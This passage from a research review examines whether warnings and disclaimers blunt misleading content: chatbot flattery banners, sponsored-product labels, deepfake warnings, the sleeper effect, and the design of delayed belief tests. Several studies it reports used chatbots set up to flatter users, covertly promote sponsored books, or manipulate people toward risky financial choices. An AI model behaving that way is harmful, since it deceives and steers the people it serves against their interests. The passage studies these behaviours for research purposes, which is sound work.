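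That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the statistically significant effects were barely larger than some of the others. A fall of 0.11 in perceived objectivity was significant, while a fall of 0.09 in people's belief that they were in the right was not. For the two flattery warnings, the 95% confidence intervals for that belief extended to falls of 0.19 and 0.20, so the researchers can't rule out a fall of 0.15, which they had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. The warnings had little effect on trust and probably little on the chatbot's influence.

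The experiment also had no group that talked to a chatbot without the flattery, so it can't show how much influence the banners could have removed. It didn't measure belief in a false claim, since whether someone was in the right in a quarrel is partly a matter of opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, which the banners did not change. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. The researchers leave open whether the usual notice that a chatbot may make mistakes works better against factual errors.

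A "Sponsored" label discloses that someone stands to gain from what people choose. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog of about 5,500. A randomly chosen fifth of the books on offer were sponsored. In one group, a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, and the researchers told participants so in a warning at the start and with a label beside each sponsored book.

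| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with the warning and labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% |

Compared with the neutral chatbot, active promotion added 34.4 percentage points and the labels removed 5.7 of them, a discount rate of about 17%. The drop was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report, the true change could plausibly range from a drop of about 13 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have removed over a third of the chatbot's influence or none of it. The unlabeled group took part in January and the labeled group in February, so different kinds of people may have signed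 up, which adds some uncertainty.

A shopper may know that a book is sponsored and still like it, so choosing one isn't a mistake in the way that believing a false claim is. But many people who saw the labels seem to have been unaware of what the chatbot was doing. When Salvi and colleagues asked which products it had favored, accuracy averaged only 35% with the labels and 18% without them. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell as much among people who had seen the labels, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

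### Warnings that a particular video is fake

A warning that a specific piece of content is fake gives people a much better reason to discount it. Clark and Lewandowsky tested such warnings in three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first two used the video of the bribe confession by John Carter, a fictional local official. The researchers made it by filming one actor and replacing his face with another's. The third used a video in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confesses to her followers that she ate meat. An AI tool generated that video after training on three minutes of footage of an actor telling an unrelated story.

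Warnings came before the video, with a brief explanation of deepfakes. All three experiments used the specific warning described earlier, and the second also used the general one. In the second and third experiments, some people saw the specific warning before a genuine recording, so the warning was false.

After watching the video, participants rated the person's guilt and explained their answers. The table shows how many in each group thought the person was guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

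| Video and warning | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out by noise | 12% | 10% | – |
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 86% | 88% |
| Deepfake, general warning | – | 63% | – |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Genuine video, no warning | – | 90% | 83% |
| Genuine video, general warning | – | 82% | – |
| Genuine video, specific warning | – | 66% | 79% |

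One participant wrote, "He admitted that he took the money." Another, who declined to call Carter guilty, wrote, "I can't say based on a fake video." The second participant heeded the warning, but in the first experiment, just 10 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning gave it as their only reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say."

Only the second experiment has all the groups needed to calculate a discount rate. On a seven-point scale, the average guilt rating was –0.29 when noise hid the confession, 2.14 after the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 after the deepfake with the specific warning. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's effect, leaving 0.91 points. Each of these groups had 34 to 48 people, so the discount rate has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points.

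The other two experiments support the conclusion that some influence remains, but are weaker evidence of how much. In the first, the fake confession made people think Carter less suitable for public office despite the warning, but there was no unwarned group for comparison. Everyone in the third heard the confession, so Clark and Lewandowsky compared the average after the warning (1.04) with the midpoint of the scale. This is reasonable if people who know nothing about Palmer would answer "impossible to say." In the first two experiments, people who hadn't heard the confession answered slightly below the midpoint, so the comparison probably doesn't exaggerate the effect by much.

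Some warned viewers didn't believe the warning, but others believed it and were still influenced by the video. In the second experiment, 21 of the 47 people who saw either warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake still relied on what Carter said. In the third, 15 of the 30 people who saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake did the same. The selection problem described earlier affects these viewers' average ratings but not their written explanations, which show people using a confession that they themselves call fake.

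The attention check may have somewhat inflated the video's measured influence on warned viewers. In the first two experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky excluded people who had watched the confession but couldn't say where Carter had hidden the money, which he revealed in the closing seconds. Some viewers might have failed this check because they stopped listening once they were told the video was fake, so excluding them would have removed some of the people whom the warning had influenced most. In the third experiment, though, only 15 of 238 people failed the check, and a majority of warned viewers still relied on the confession.

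Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that flagging deepfakes is not enough and that platforms and regulators should consider removing or banning them. The experiments support the first claim. Whether the influence that remains after a warning justifies removal depends on how much harm a video could do and how often people would flag genuine videos by mistake. In the second experiment, a mistaken warning lowered the average guilt score from 2.18 to 1.29 among people who had watched a real confession.

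### Does discrediting the witness help?

Spearing and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK, to test whether a warning works better when people also have reason to distrust the person in the video. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run that mentioned a local politician, Christian Whittaker, only as someone commenting on the state of the roads. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip of a woman who said she had seen Whittaker driving the car. Some of them first read that the clip had been "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false." A control group read only the briefing.

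In the first experiment, the woman spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. The Indian-accented version produced higher guilt scores, even though earlier research had found that people trust foreign accents less. British listeners may have been better at noticing flaws in an artificial voice with a familiar accent. The warning reduced guilt scores about equally for both accents.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered guilt scores, as did the warning, but the warning had a smaller effect when the voiceover had discredited her. Together, the two removed only about half of the influence that the clip had when the voiceover presented her as a respected doctor and there was no warning.

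If the groups were of equal size, the published test statistics imply discount rates for the warning of about 40% in the first experiment and, in the second, about a third for the respected doctor and a fifth for the discredited socialite. These rates are lower than the 63% for the Carter video, though the margin of error on that figure is wide enough that the difference could be partly chance. The wording may also matter, because "likely to be false" leaves some possibility that the accusation is true, so a careful viewer need not discount it completely.

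By the same estimates, warned viewers gave guilt scores nearly half a standard deviation higher when the voiceover praised the woman. Anyone fully convinced that the clip was fake should have ignored the voiceover, because she never made the accusation. The warned viewers seem to have kept weighing her words as testimony. Some presumably thought there was a fair chance that the clip was real, in which case her record would be relevant.

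The warning also changed opinions of the video more than those of the politician. It raised ratings of how likely the clip was to be a deepfake by about 1.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.9 in the second, while guilt scores fell by about 0.8 and 0.5. Spearing and colleagues note that asking directly whether the video was a deepfake may have suggested the expected answer. If so, fewer people accepted the warning than the ratings indicate.

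These conditions probably favored the warning. It appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, whereas a label on social media is easy to miss.

### Disclosures inside a conversation

In text conversations with their secretly manipulative chatbot, Smith and colleagues found a much larger reduction. The chatbot might, for example, nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Their disclosure tool, DISARM, did nothing during the first three replies, then showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and gave a short tutorial.

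From then on, a tag beneath each manipulative reply showed whether the reply used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how the tactic might affect the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary of the whole conversation was available in a corner of the window.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them. The figure of 78% is the 12-point difference (95% confidence interval: about 8 to 16) divided by 15.3. Participants also trusted the chatbot's intentions less with the disclosures, rating them 3.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 without them.

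The tags in this experiment were more accurate than a real product's would be. The chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took the tags from that plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it barely agreed with two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

The disclosures may also have changed what the chatbot said, because it was instructed to back off when a user resisted. People who pushed back after seeing a tag would have faced less pressure, so some of the 12 points could come from weaker persuasion rather than from people discounting what they read. This could explain all 12 points only if many people resisted, and about 40% of the messages from people who saw the disclosures showed no resistance. Any part of the effect that came from the chatbot backing off wouldn't occur with a fixed text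 like the Halden item, which stays the same however skeptical the reader is.

### Do specificity and placement explain the difference?

| Experiment | What the label told people | What the researchers measured | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Lewandowsky, second | Deepfakes exist | Belief in guilt | 58% |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, second | This video is a deepfake | Belief in guilt | 63% |
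| Spearing and colleagues, first | This video is a deepfake and probably false | Belief in guilt | About 40% |
| Spearing and colleagues, second | The same | Belief in guilt | About 20% to 33% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may flatter you | Trust, and judgment of one's own conduct | Unknown |
| Salvi and colleagues | This book is sponsored | Choice of book | 17% |
| Smith and colleagues | This reply is manipulative, in this way and for this reason | Belief in a harmful claim | 78%, if beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same |

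The more specific labels in the table tend to do better, but this is weak evidence because the experiments differ in many other ways. Comparing labels within a single experiment is safer.

In the Carter experiment, the general warning lowered average guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, but the groups were small, so the specific warning could have been better by up to half a standard deviation. There was a hint of this in participants' written reasons. Among those who watched the deepfake, 63% relied on the confession after the general warning and 47% after the specific one, though this gap could also be due to chance. Clark and Lewandowsky also cite Clayton and colleagues' (2020) study of false news stories, in which "rated false" tags worked better than general warnings.

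Specific warnings have a clearer advantage over general ones in limiting how much belief in true content falls. The general warning also lowered belief in the genuine Carter confession, so Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings. But specific warnings may create a different problem. According to research that Spearing and colleagues cite, labeling some misleading items can lead people to assume that unlabeled ones are accurate.

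None of these experiments varied placement alone. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so they can't tell which of these reduced the belief shift. Their interviews with 12 people about an early version provide some evidence that placement affects whether people read a disclosure. Participants noticed the tags under the replies but rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat, which they found overwhelming.

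Putting a label close to the persuasive text is evidently not enough, since the "Sponsored" labels stood right beside the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues' analysis of the conversations suggests a reason. The two techniques that best predicted the choice of a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, and nothing on the screen marked those descriptions as part of the promotion. The researchers didn't assign the techniques at random, so this is only a correlation, but it fits the finding that shoppers were poor at identifying what the chatbot had favored.

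DISARM, by contrast, marked the manipulative words themselves and explained their purpose. This may be why it did so much better, although the responsive chatbot and the accurate tags could also explain it.

The Halden item could provide a cleaner test. Four groups of readers would see a note, either at the top of the page or beside the sentences about lead. The note would say either that the text may contain invented material or that the report of lead is invented. A fifth group would read the text without the claim, and a sixth would read the claim without a note. With 400 readers per group, the test would need 2,400 readers. The researchers could then estimate the effects of specificity and placement separately, and check whether being close to the claim helps a specific note more than a general one.

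### From video to text

Most of the experiments that measured belief after a definite warning used video, and there is reason to expect different results with text. Many viewers relied on what they saw to decide whether a video was fake. Of the 110 people in Clark and Lewandowsky's three experiments who received the specific warning and thought the video was a deepfake, 76 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw, and only 40 mentioned the warning. An invented written news item has no visual flaws to notice, so its readers depend much more on the label.

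Text may also influence people less than video even without a warning, because watching a man confess is more vivid than reading that he did. That could leave less influence after a warning, even if the warning works no better. It is unlikely to remove the problem, since students kept blaming paint and gas for the warehouse fire after reading only short printed messages.

The source of the warning also differs. Viewers of the deepfakes had to trust an unnamed party, apparently the social media platform, that someone else's video was fake. The Halden note comes from the assistant that wrote the story. Walter and Tukachinsky's finding about original sources suggests that this note might remove more than the 63% that the specific warning removed in the Carter experiment. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing warnings from different sources, including the creator of the content, which would be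 especially useful for AI-written text.

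## Can a disclaimed claim gain influence as time passes?

Most of the experiments described so far asked people what they believed soon after they had read or watched something. But someone who reads the Halden item may not see the brand again until weeks later, in a shop, on a box without the note. By then they will have forgotten some of the story and perhaps all of the note. Whether they believe the claim more or less than at first depends on whether the note or the story has lost its effect faster.

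In psychology, the sleeper effect is a delayed increase in the influence of a message that came with a discounting cue. The cue, such as a disreputable source or a disclaimer, gives people a reason to distrust the message. The effect is absolute if belief in the message rises over time, and relative if belief falls, but by less than among people who received the same message without the cue.

### The arithmetic of a delayed rise

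In the Halden experiment, the claim at first adds 40 points to a baseline of 20, and the note removes 25. This leaves belief at 35. Suppose that two weeks later the claim adds only 25 points and the note removes only 5. Belief would then be 20 + 25 − 5 = 40, so it would have risen even though both effects had shrunk.

Write C for the points that the claim adds on its own and D for the points that the disclaimer removes, with 0 for the first test and 1 for the second:

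change in belief = (D₀ − D₁) − (C₀ − C₁)

Belief rises in absolute terms only if the disclaimer's effect shrinks by more points than the claim's. In the example, the note's effect shrinks by 20 points and the claim's by 15. If the note still removed 15 points after two weeks, its effect would have shrunk by only 10, and belief would have fallen from 35 to 30. That would be a relative sleeper effect, because belief among people who never saw the note fell further, from 60 to 45. A relative sleeper effect requires only that the disclaimer's effect shrink, so it should be much more common than an absolute one.

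A weak disclaimer can't produce an absolute rise in this example. If a note lowered belief by 10 points at first, forgetting it could add back only those 10, while the claim's own effect fades by 15. A note that removed all 40 points would leave belief at 20 at first, and if readers then forgot it completely, belief would climb to 45. The disclaimer with the largest effect in an immediate test therefore leaves the most room for a later rise. It still isn't worse than the weak note, because readers who forgot either one would end up at 45.

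The result also depends on when the second test takes place. The table extends the example by assuming that each effect keeps a fixed fraction of its size each week.

| Weeks after reading | Claim adds | Note removes | Belief with the note | Belief without the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 31.6 | 11.2 | 40.4 | 51.6 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 1.0 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
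| 8 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

A researcher who tested people immediately and again after four weeks would see almost no change and might conclude that nothing had happened.

These figures assume that belief in the no-claim arm stays at 20, but it may not. Prike and colleagues found that people who had never read the false causes used in their study relied on them more after a week. A rise that also occurs in the no-claim arm is not an absolute sleeper effect. Neither is a recovery from below the baseline, as when a denial first lowers belief to 12 and it later returns to 20. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, call this a nonpersisting boomerang effect. A study needs a no-claim arm at each test to rule out both.

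### How psychologists found the effect and doubted it

Carl Hovland and colleagues came across the effect during the Second World War, while studying how an army propaganda film, *The Battle of Britain*, changed American soldiers' opinions. They questioned some soldiers five days after the film and others nine weeks after. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger at nine weeks. Persuasion normally fades, so the researchers suggested that soldiers had at first distrusted the film as propaganda and later forgotten where their ideas came from. This was a guess, because the researchers had not varied how much the soldiers trusted the film.

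In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested the idea with articles on antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of movie theaters. They attributed each article to a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. People at first agreed more with the articles from trustworthy sources, but over time those articles lost influence, while the ones from untrustworthy sources held steady or gained slightly. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated the gains on the four subjects as 0.13, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.32 standard deviations. All were in the predicted direction, but any one could have been due to chance.

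Gillig and Greenwald originally planned to use the sleeper effect to study how long people go on rejecting a message, but they reported in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (1974) that they couldn't produce it. In the three experiments that Kumkale and Albarracín later pooled, agreement with a distrusted source rose by 0.15 standard deviations in one set of participants and fell by 0.07 in another set, who had read arguments for the opposite view beforehand. Gillig and Greenwald did find the relative pattern and considered it reliable, but they argued that it was not what Hovland had originally described. A 1973 review had already advised researchers to accept that there was no effect.

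That advice was stronger than the data supported. The 95% confidence interval around Gillig and Greenwald's rise of 0.15 runs from –0.17 to 0.47, which includes both no effect and a fairly large one. Small samples were typical in this research. The median group that received a discounting cue had 27 people, and a study that tested a group of that size twice would miss a change of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time.

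Charles Gruder and colleagues argued that most earlier studies could not have found an absolute effect, because either the message was not persuasive enough or the cue did not cancel it at first. Their two experiments, published in 1978, are closer to the Halden case than most studies in this literature, because the cue was usually a disclaimer at the end of a text. Some readers saw a statement designed to provoke *reactance*, the urge to resist when someone seems to be telling you what to think, either instead of the disclaimer or along with it. The table gives Kumkale and Albarracín's estimates in standard deviations.

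| Message or cue | Agreement at first, compared with people who read no message | Change by the later test |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: four-day working week, disclaimer | –0.01 | +0.44 |
| First experiment: turning at red lights, disclaimer | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Second experiment: disclaimer calling the conclusion false | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Second experiment: reactance statement | 0.34 | +0.17 |
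| Second experiment: disclaimer repeating the conclusion and calling it wrong | 0.15 | +0.23 |
| Second experiment: reactance statement and disclaimer repeating the conclusion | –0.02 | +0.39 |
| Second experiment: reactance statement and disclaimer not repeating it | 0.07 | +0.44 |

Only the three largest increases were statistically significant, and they came in the three groups where the cue had at first removed almost all of the message's effect. Adding the two columns shows roughly where each group ended up, assuming that people who read no message did not change their minds in the meantime. The seven totals lie between 0.33 and 0.51. The disclaimers' effects differed much less at the later test than on the first day, as they would if readers had forgotten the disclaimers. In the second experiment, no more than 6% of any group could recall the cue at the later test.

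Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, because groups that happened to score low at first would tend to score higher later. Kumkale and Albarracín found the same relationship across 26 datasets and acknowledged that it was "perhaps a statistical necessity."

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 16 computer-controlled experiments and then repeated Gruder's procedure. Agreement rose over time mostly when the cue came after the message. In the replication, it rose by 0.23 standard deviations after a 300-word message and 0.30 after a 1,000-word one when the cue came last, but fell by 0.08 when the cue came first. The rise was also more likely when people underlined the main arguments as they read and rated the source's credibility as soon as they learned about it. When Kumkale and Albarracín pooled these experiments, the average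 rise was 0.26 where people had underlined the arguments and read the cue last, and between 0.01 and 0.04 under all other conditions.

Two years earlier, the same group had used the sleeper effect as a cautionary example. In *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?*, Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues (1986) argued that researchers show confirmation bias when they keep revising a procedure until it produces the result their theory predicts, and that they then claim too much for that result. Their own procedure for producing the sleeper effect is open to a version of this criticism. Its results are good evidence that a discounted message can gain influence, but weak evidence that this often happens in ordinary reading.

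### What the pooled studies found

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. The first delayed test came after an average of 18 days, and the table shows how much agreement with the message changed in that time.

| What people received | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Message from a credible source | –0.21 |
| Message with no information about the source | –0.11 |
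| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

On average, there was a relative sleeper effect but no absolute one. Agreement rose slightly among people who had received a discounting cue, but it rose just as much among people who had read nothing.

Right after the message, people who had received the cue agreed with the message 0.19 standard deviations more than people who had read no message. At the later test, the gap was 0.30. Both gaps are small, and on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 they would be about 5 and 7.5 points. They are averages from partly different sets of experiments, so they are poor evidence that the influence grew, but they give no sign that the false impression faded.

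Averages across such varied experiments can hide a rise that occurs only under some conditions. The next table shows the change among people who received a discounting cue.

| | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message once | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Read it more than once | –0.06 | +0.24 |
| Subject of little personal relevance | –0.01 | +0.09 |
| Subject of high personal relevance | –0.06 | +0.26 |
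| Little or moderate prior knowledge | –0.06 | +0.05 |
| High prior knowledge | +0.02 | +0.25 |

Agreement clearly rose only when the cue came last and people had the opportunity or motivation to think about the message. Under these conditions, Kumkale and Albarracín found a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation, significantly more than the change among people who read nothing.

The three large figures in the last column come mostly from the same experiments, so they are not independent findings. Of the ten data sets with a highly relevant subject and a late cue, seven come from Gruder's two experiments and two from the replication by Pratkanis and colleagues. The evidence for an absolute effect therefore depends heavily on one procedure.

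Two other studies support this. Mazursky and Schul showed people an advertisement for a new car and then withdrew its message. Agreement later rose by 0.59 standard deviations among people asked to imagine driving the car and think about the arguments, but fell by 0.26 among people without these instructions. Priester and colleagues found a rise of 0.61 among people who generally enjoy thinking hard and a fall of 0.17 among those who don't. Both studies were small, with wide margins of error.

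Disclaimers produced larger rises than distrusted sources did (0.22 against 0.02). Part of the reason is that the disclaimers all came after the message, while most of the sources came before it. When people learned about the source afterwards, the rise was 0.09, still below the 0.22 for disclaimers. Only one report in the collection put reservations inside the text, as a hedged article would. Agreement with its two messages changed by –0.09 and +0.24, with margins of error of about 0.6, so it provides almost no evidence about hedges.

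The Halden note is an explicit disclaimer and comes after the claim, and both features are associated with a rise. But most readers would see the item once and have little interest in water filters. For them, the pooled figures suggest a rise of about 0.1 standard deviations, or 2 to 3 points, which is hardly more than the drift among people who read nothing. A parent who had just bought a Halden filter would read more closely. For such a reader, a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation would be about 6 points, close to the 5-point rise in the example.

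Moving the note to the top of the page might prevent the rise without reducing what readers believe in the end. When the cue came last and people were thinking carefully, their first answers were 0.11 standard deviations above those of people who had read no message. Under the other conditions, including all those with the cue first, they were 0.29 above. The first group's answers then rose, so the two groups probably ended up not far apart.

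Kumkale and Albarracín found no sign that a longer delay made the effect larger. They suggest this is because people forget the arguments as fast as the cue. The result would also make sense if belief rises for a week or two and then falls, as in the Halden table. More recent work, including *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021), has found that belief in fake news headlines that carried warnings rose after a delay.

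### Does the disclaimer come loose, or does its effect fade?

Hovland first proposed that people forget the cue, but when he and Weiss asked participants, many could still name the distrusted source. They therefore proposed that the cue becomes detached from the message in memory, which psychologists call *dissociation*. If asked, a reader would still know that the Halden item ended with a note calling it invented, but they would not think of the note when they saw a Halden filter and remembered something about lead.

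Pratkanis and colleagues offered a different account, *differential decay*, in which the message and the cue have opposite effects that wear off at different rates. What people learn first tends to last longer than what they learn second, so a cue at the end loses its effect sooner than the arguments before it, even if people still link the two.

If people still remember the cue but no longer connect it with the claim, reminding them of it should make them discount the claim again. When Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people reminded of the distrusted source just before the later test, and rose by 0.11 among the others. Either change could be due to chance, though both are in the direction that dissociation predicts. However, a reminder also presents the cue again, which would lower agreement even if the original cue had lost all its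 effect.

The importance of placement seems to favor differential decay, since dissociation alone doesn't explain why a late cue would separate from the message more easily than an early one. But placement also changes how people read. Someone who learns at the start that a source is unreliable may skip the arguments, or may find them convincing and disregard the warning. In either case, the message and the cue don't both have a strong initial effect, which an absolute rise requires.

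Memory tests haven't settled which account is right either. In the 11 data sets that recorded how many people recalled the cue, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer did, which fits both accounts. Kumkale and Albarracín recommend testing whether people recognize the cue as well as whether they recall it. Readers who can't recall a disclaimer unprompted but can pick it out of a list haven't completely forgotten it. The answer may make little practical difference to a publisher, because under either account the remedy is to repeat the disclaimer wherever the claim comes up again.

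Dissociation might also happen sooner than the usual two-week delay suggests. In the waterworks experiment, participants who learned only afterwards that the accuser was a blogger did not detectably discount his accusation 45 minutes later. Hey and colleagues did not measure agreement right after the description, so nobody knows whether these participants discounted the accusation at first and then stopped, or never discounted it.

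### Stories that persuade more later

A fiction label is a discounting cue too, though a vague one. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter had 81 people read either a story containing true and false assertions about the real world or a control story without them. The false assertions changed people's beliefs right away, and the change was larger in a group tested two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after the story, but certainty was back to normal after two weeks. Appel and Richter concluded that readers had absorbed the false assertions into their general knowledge.

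This is an absolute sleeper effect, but the experiment can't show that the fiction label caused it. That would require a comparison group that read the same assertions as fact. If that group's belief had started higher and then fallen towards that of the story's readers, the label would have lowered belief at first and later lost its effect. Without such a group, it is equally possible that readers caught up in the story never discounted its details, and that their belief grew for some other reason. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the 81 participants were split across two texts and two testing times.

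*These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (2018) found that conspiracist fiction did not persuade people, and suggests that stories may need strong arguments when the audience is likely to be skeptical. A passing mention of lead in a brand of water filter is much less provocative than a government conspiracy, so a short story about Halden might be closer to Appel and Richter's material, although neither study tested a claim about a product.

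### Does familiarity outlast the memory that a claim was false?

A claim can also gain influence by becoming familiar, since repeated statements tend to seem truer (the illusory truth effect). The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Someone who has forgotten the Halden note may therefore find the idea of lead in the filters more plausible the next time it comes up.

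*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies with disappointing results that were probably missing. The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones.

The effect of familiarity on belief averaged 0.46 when the test followed immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. These averages come from different studies, and Ye and colleagues found no steady decline after adjusting for other differences between the studies. Familiarity can evidently raise belief for more than a week, though probably by less than at first.

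*The Trajectory of Truth* (2021) explains that if repeated statements seem truer because people forget where they first met them, the effect should grow with time, much as the sleeper effect does. If the effect comes from ease of processing or a sense of familiarity, it should shrink. The averages in the meta-analysis fit the second explanation better.

Repetition raised ratings by 0.43 standard deviations when there was no sign at first reading that a statement was false. When there was a sign, such as a correction, a phrase like "it is unlikely that" or an unreliable source, people rated repeated statements 0.18 standard deviations lower than new ones. Knowing that a statement is false can therefore more than cancel the effect of its familiarity.

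Some signs may work better than others. "False" labels seemed to do nothing, while feedback after people had read the statements seemed to work best. But there were only five results for labels and seven for feedback, so this ranking could easily change.

Testing whether familiarity outlasts these signs would require comparing their effect at different delays, and Ye and colleagues had too few studies of each combination to do this. They do report that when people judge whether statements are true at first reading, repetition later has much less effect (0.10 on average), but studies that varied the delay suggest that this protection mostly disappears after about two days. Familiarity lasts longer. An explicit denial may hold up better than a judgment people make for themselves, since Prike and colleagues' denials still had some effect after a week.

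A rough calculation shows how large the gain could be. Suppose people rate a repeated statement 0.18 standard deviations below a new one because they remember that it was false, and later forget this completely. If familiarity still adds 0.25 standard deviations after more than a week, the rating would rise by 0.43. Of this rise, 0.18 would only bring the statement back to the level of one they had never seen. The other 0.25, about 6 points on the Halden scale, would be belief that the sign of falsity had at first held back.

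## How is a delayed test run, and what have delayed tests found?

To find out whether belief in the Halden claim rises over two weeks, a researcher has to question some readers right away and others later. This creates two problems that an immediate experiment mostly avoids. Some people never come back for the second session, and asking someone about the claim early can change their later answer.

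### The procedure

The researcher randomly assigns each person both a text to read and a time to answer questions about it. With three texts (no claim, the claim alone, and the claim with its note) and two test times, there are six groups.

All participants should sign up for the same study and agree to a second session before random assignment, because people who are willing to come back may differ from people who aren't. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, compared tests after one minute and after two days, but they recruited the two groups through separate surveys because the sign-up instructions differed. Any difference between the two groups' results could therefore come partly from who signed up. However, they ran the immediate survey at the same time as the delayed test, so news between the two sessions can't explain a difference.

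In the first session, the delayed groups need a task after reading their text, such as rating the page layout, so that the session makes sense without a question about lead. The immediate groups do the same task before answering the belief questions.

The best delay depends on when readers are likely to use what they read. For a claim about a water filter, that might be their next shopping trip. A delay of a few months is risky because the claim may have lost most of its effect by then, so belief would rise little even if readers had forgotten the disclaimer. If the budget allows, the researcher can test additional groups after one week and four weeks, in case belief rises and then falls.

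The invitation to the second session should use a general description, such as "part two of our survey on household products", because mentioning Halden, lead or an invented story will remind people of the claim, the note or both. People should have only a day or two to respond, so that a two-week test doesn't include answers given after three weeks. In the second session, readers answer the same questions as the immediate groups in the same order, with belief in the claim tested before memory of the note.

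Some researchers instead show people the original material again, without its disclaimer, and ask them to rate it. This measures how people respond to seeing the same report again on another website. Asking only about the brand is closer to measuring how they respond to seeing a Halden box in a shop.

### Why not question the same people twice?

Testing each person twice requires fewer people and shows how individuals change. But the first test may refresh readers' memory of the disclaimer. A reader who has just answered "Did anything on the page tell you whether the item was true?" has practiced recalling the disclaimer and will probably remember it longer.

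*Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong effect of this kind. Its two experiments, with 503 and 673 people, used a video and a game that teach people to resist misinformation. The benefits faded quickly unless people took a test right after the lesson, and the second experiment suggested that the test helped by strengthening their memory of the lesson. A one-line disclaimer is much simpler than a lesson, so an early test could have a larger or smaller effect on it.

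Even a moderate effect from first-day questions could hide a rise in belief. In the earlier Halden example, the claim adds 25 points after two weeks and the note removes only 5, so belief goes from 35 to 40. Suppose answering questions on the first day makes people remember the note better, so it still removes 12.5 points. Belief would then be 20 + 25 − 12.5 = 32.5, and the researcher would report a small fall from 35, even though belief would have risen among readers outside the experiment who were never questioned.

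Some research questions require testing the same people twice. To find out whether people keep a corrected belief for as long as they remember the correction, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, measured belief and memory right after the correction and again after a week or a month. In an earlier study they describe, belief in corrected statements returned to the extent that people forgot the corrections, but did not rise above its original level. Testing people twice can link forgetting to belief, but it may understate how fast belief returns in people who take no test.

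### Two comparisons to register in advance

The table sets out the six groups, using the numbers from the earlier Halden example.

| What people read | Belief right away | Belief after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 20 | 20 |
| Claim alone | 60 | 45 |
| Claim with note | 35 | 40 |

Two comparisons matter here, and the researcher should register both before collecting data. With 0 for the immediate test and 1 for the delayed one, they are:

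rise = B₁(claim + disclaimer) − B₀(claim + disclaimer)

shrinkage of the gap = [B₀(claim) − B₀(claim + disclaimer)] − [B₁(claim) − B₁(claim + disclaimer)]

In the example, the rise (the absolute sleeper effect) is 5 points, and the shrinkage of the gap (the relative effect) is 20.

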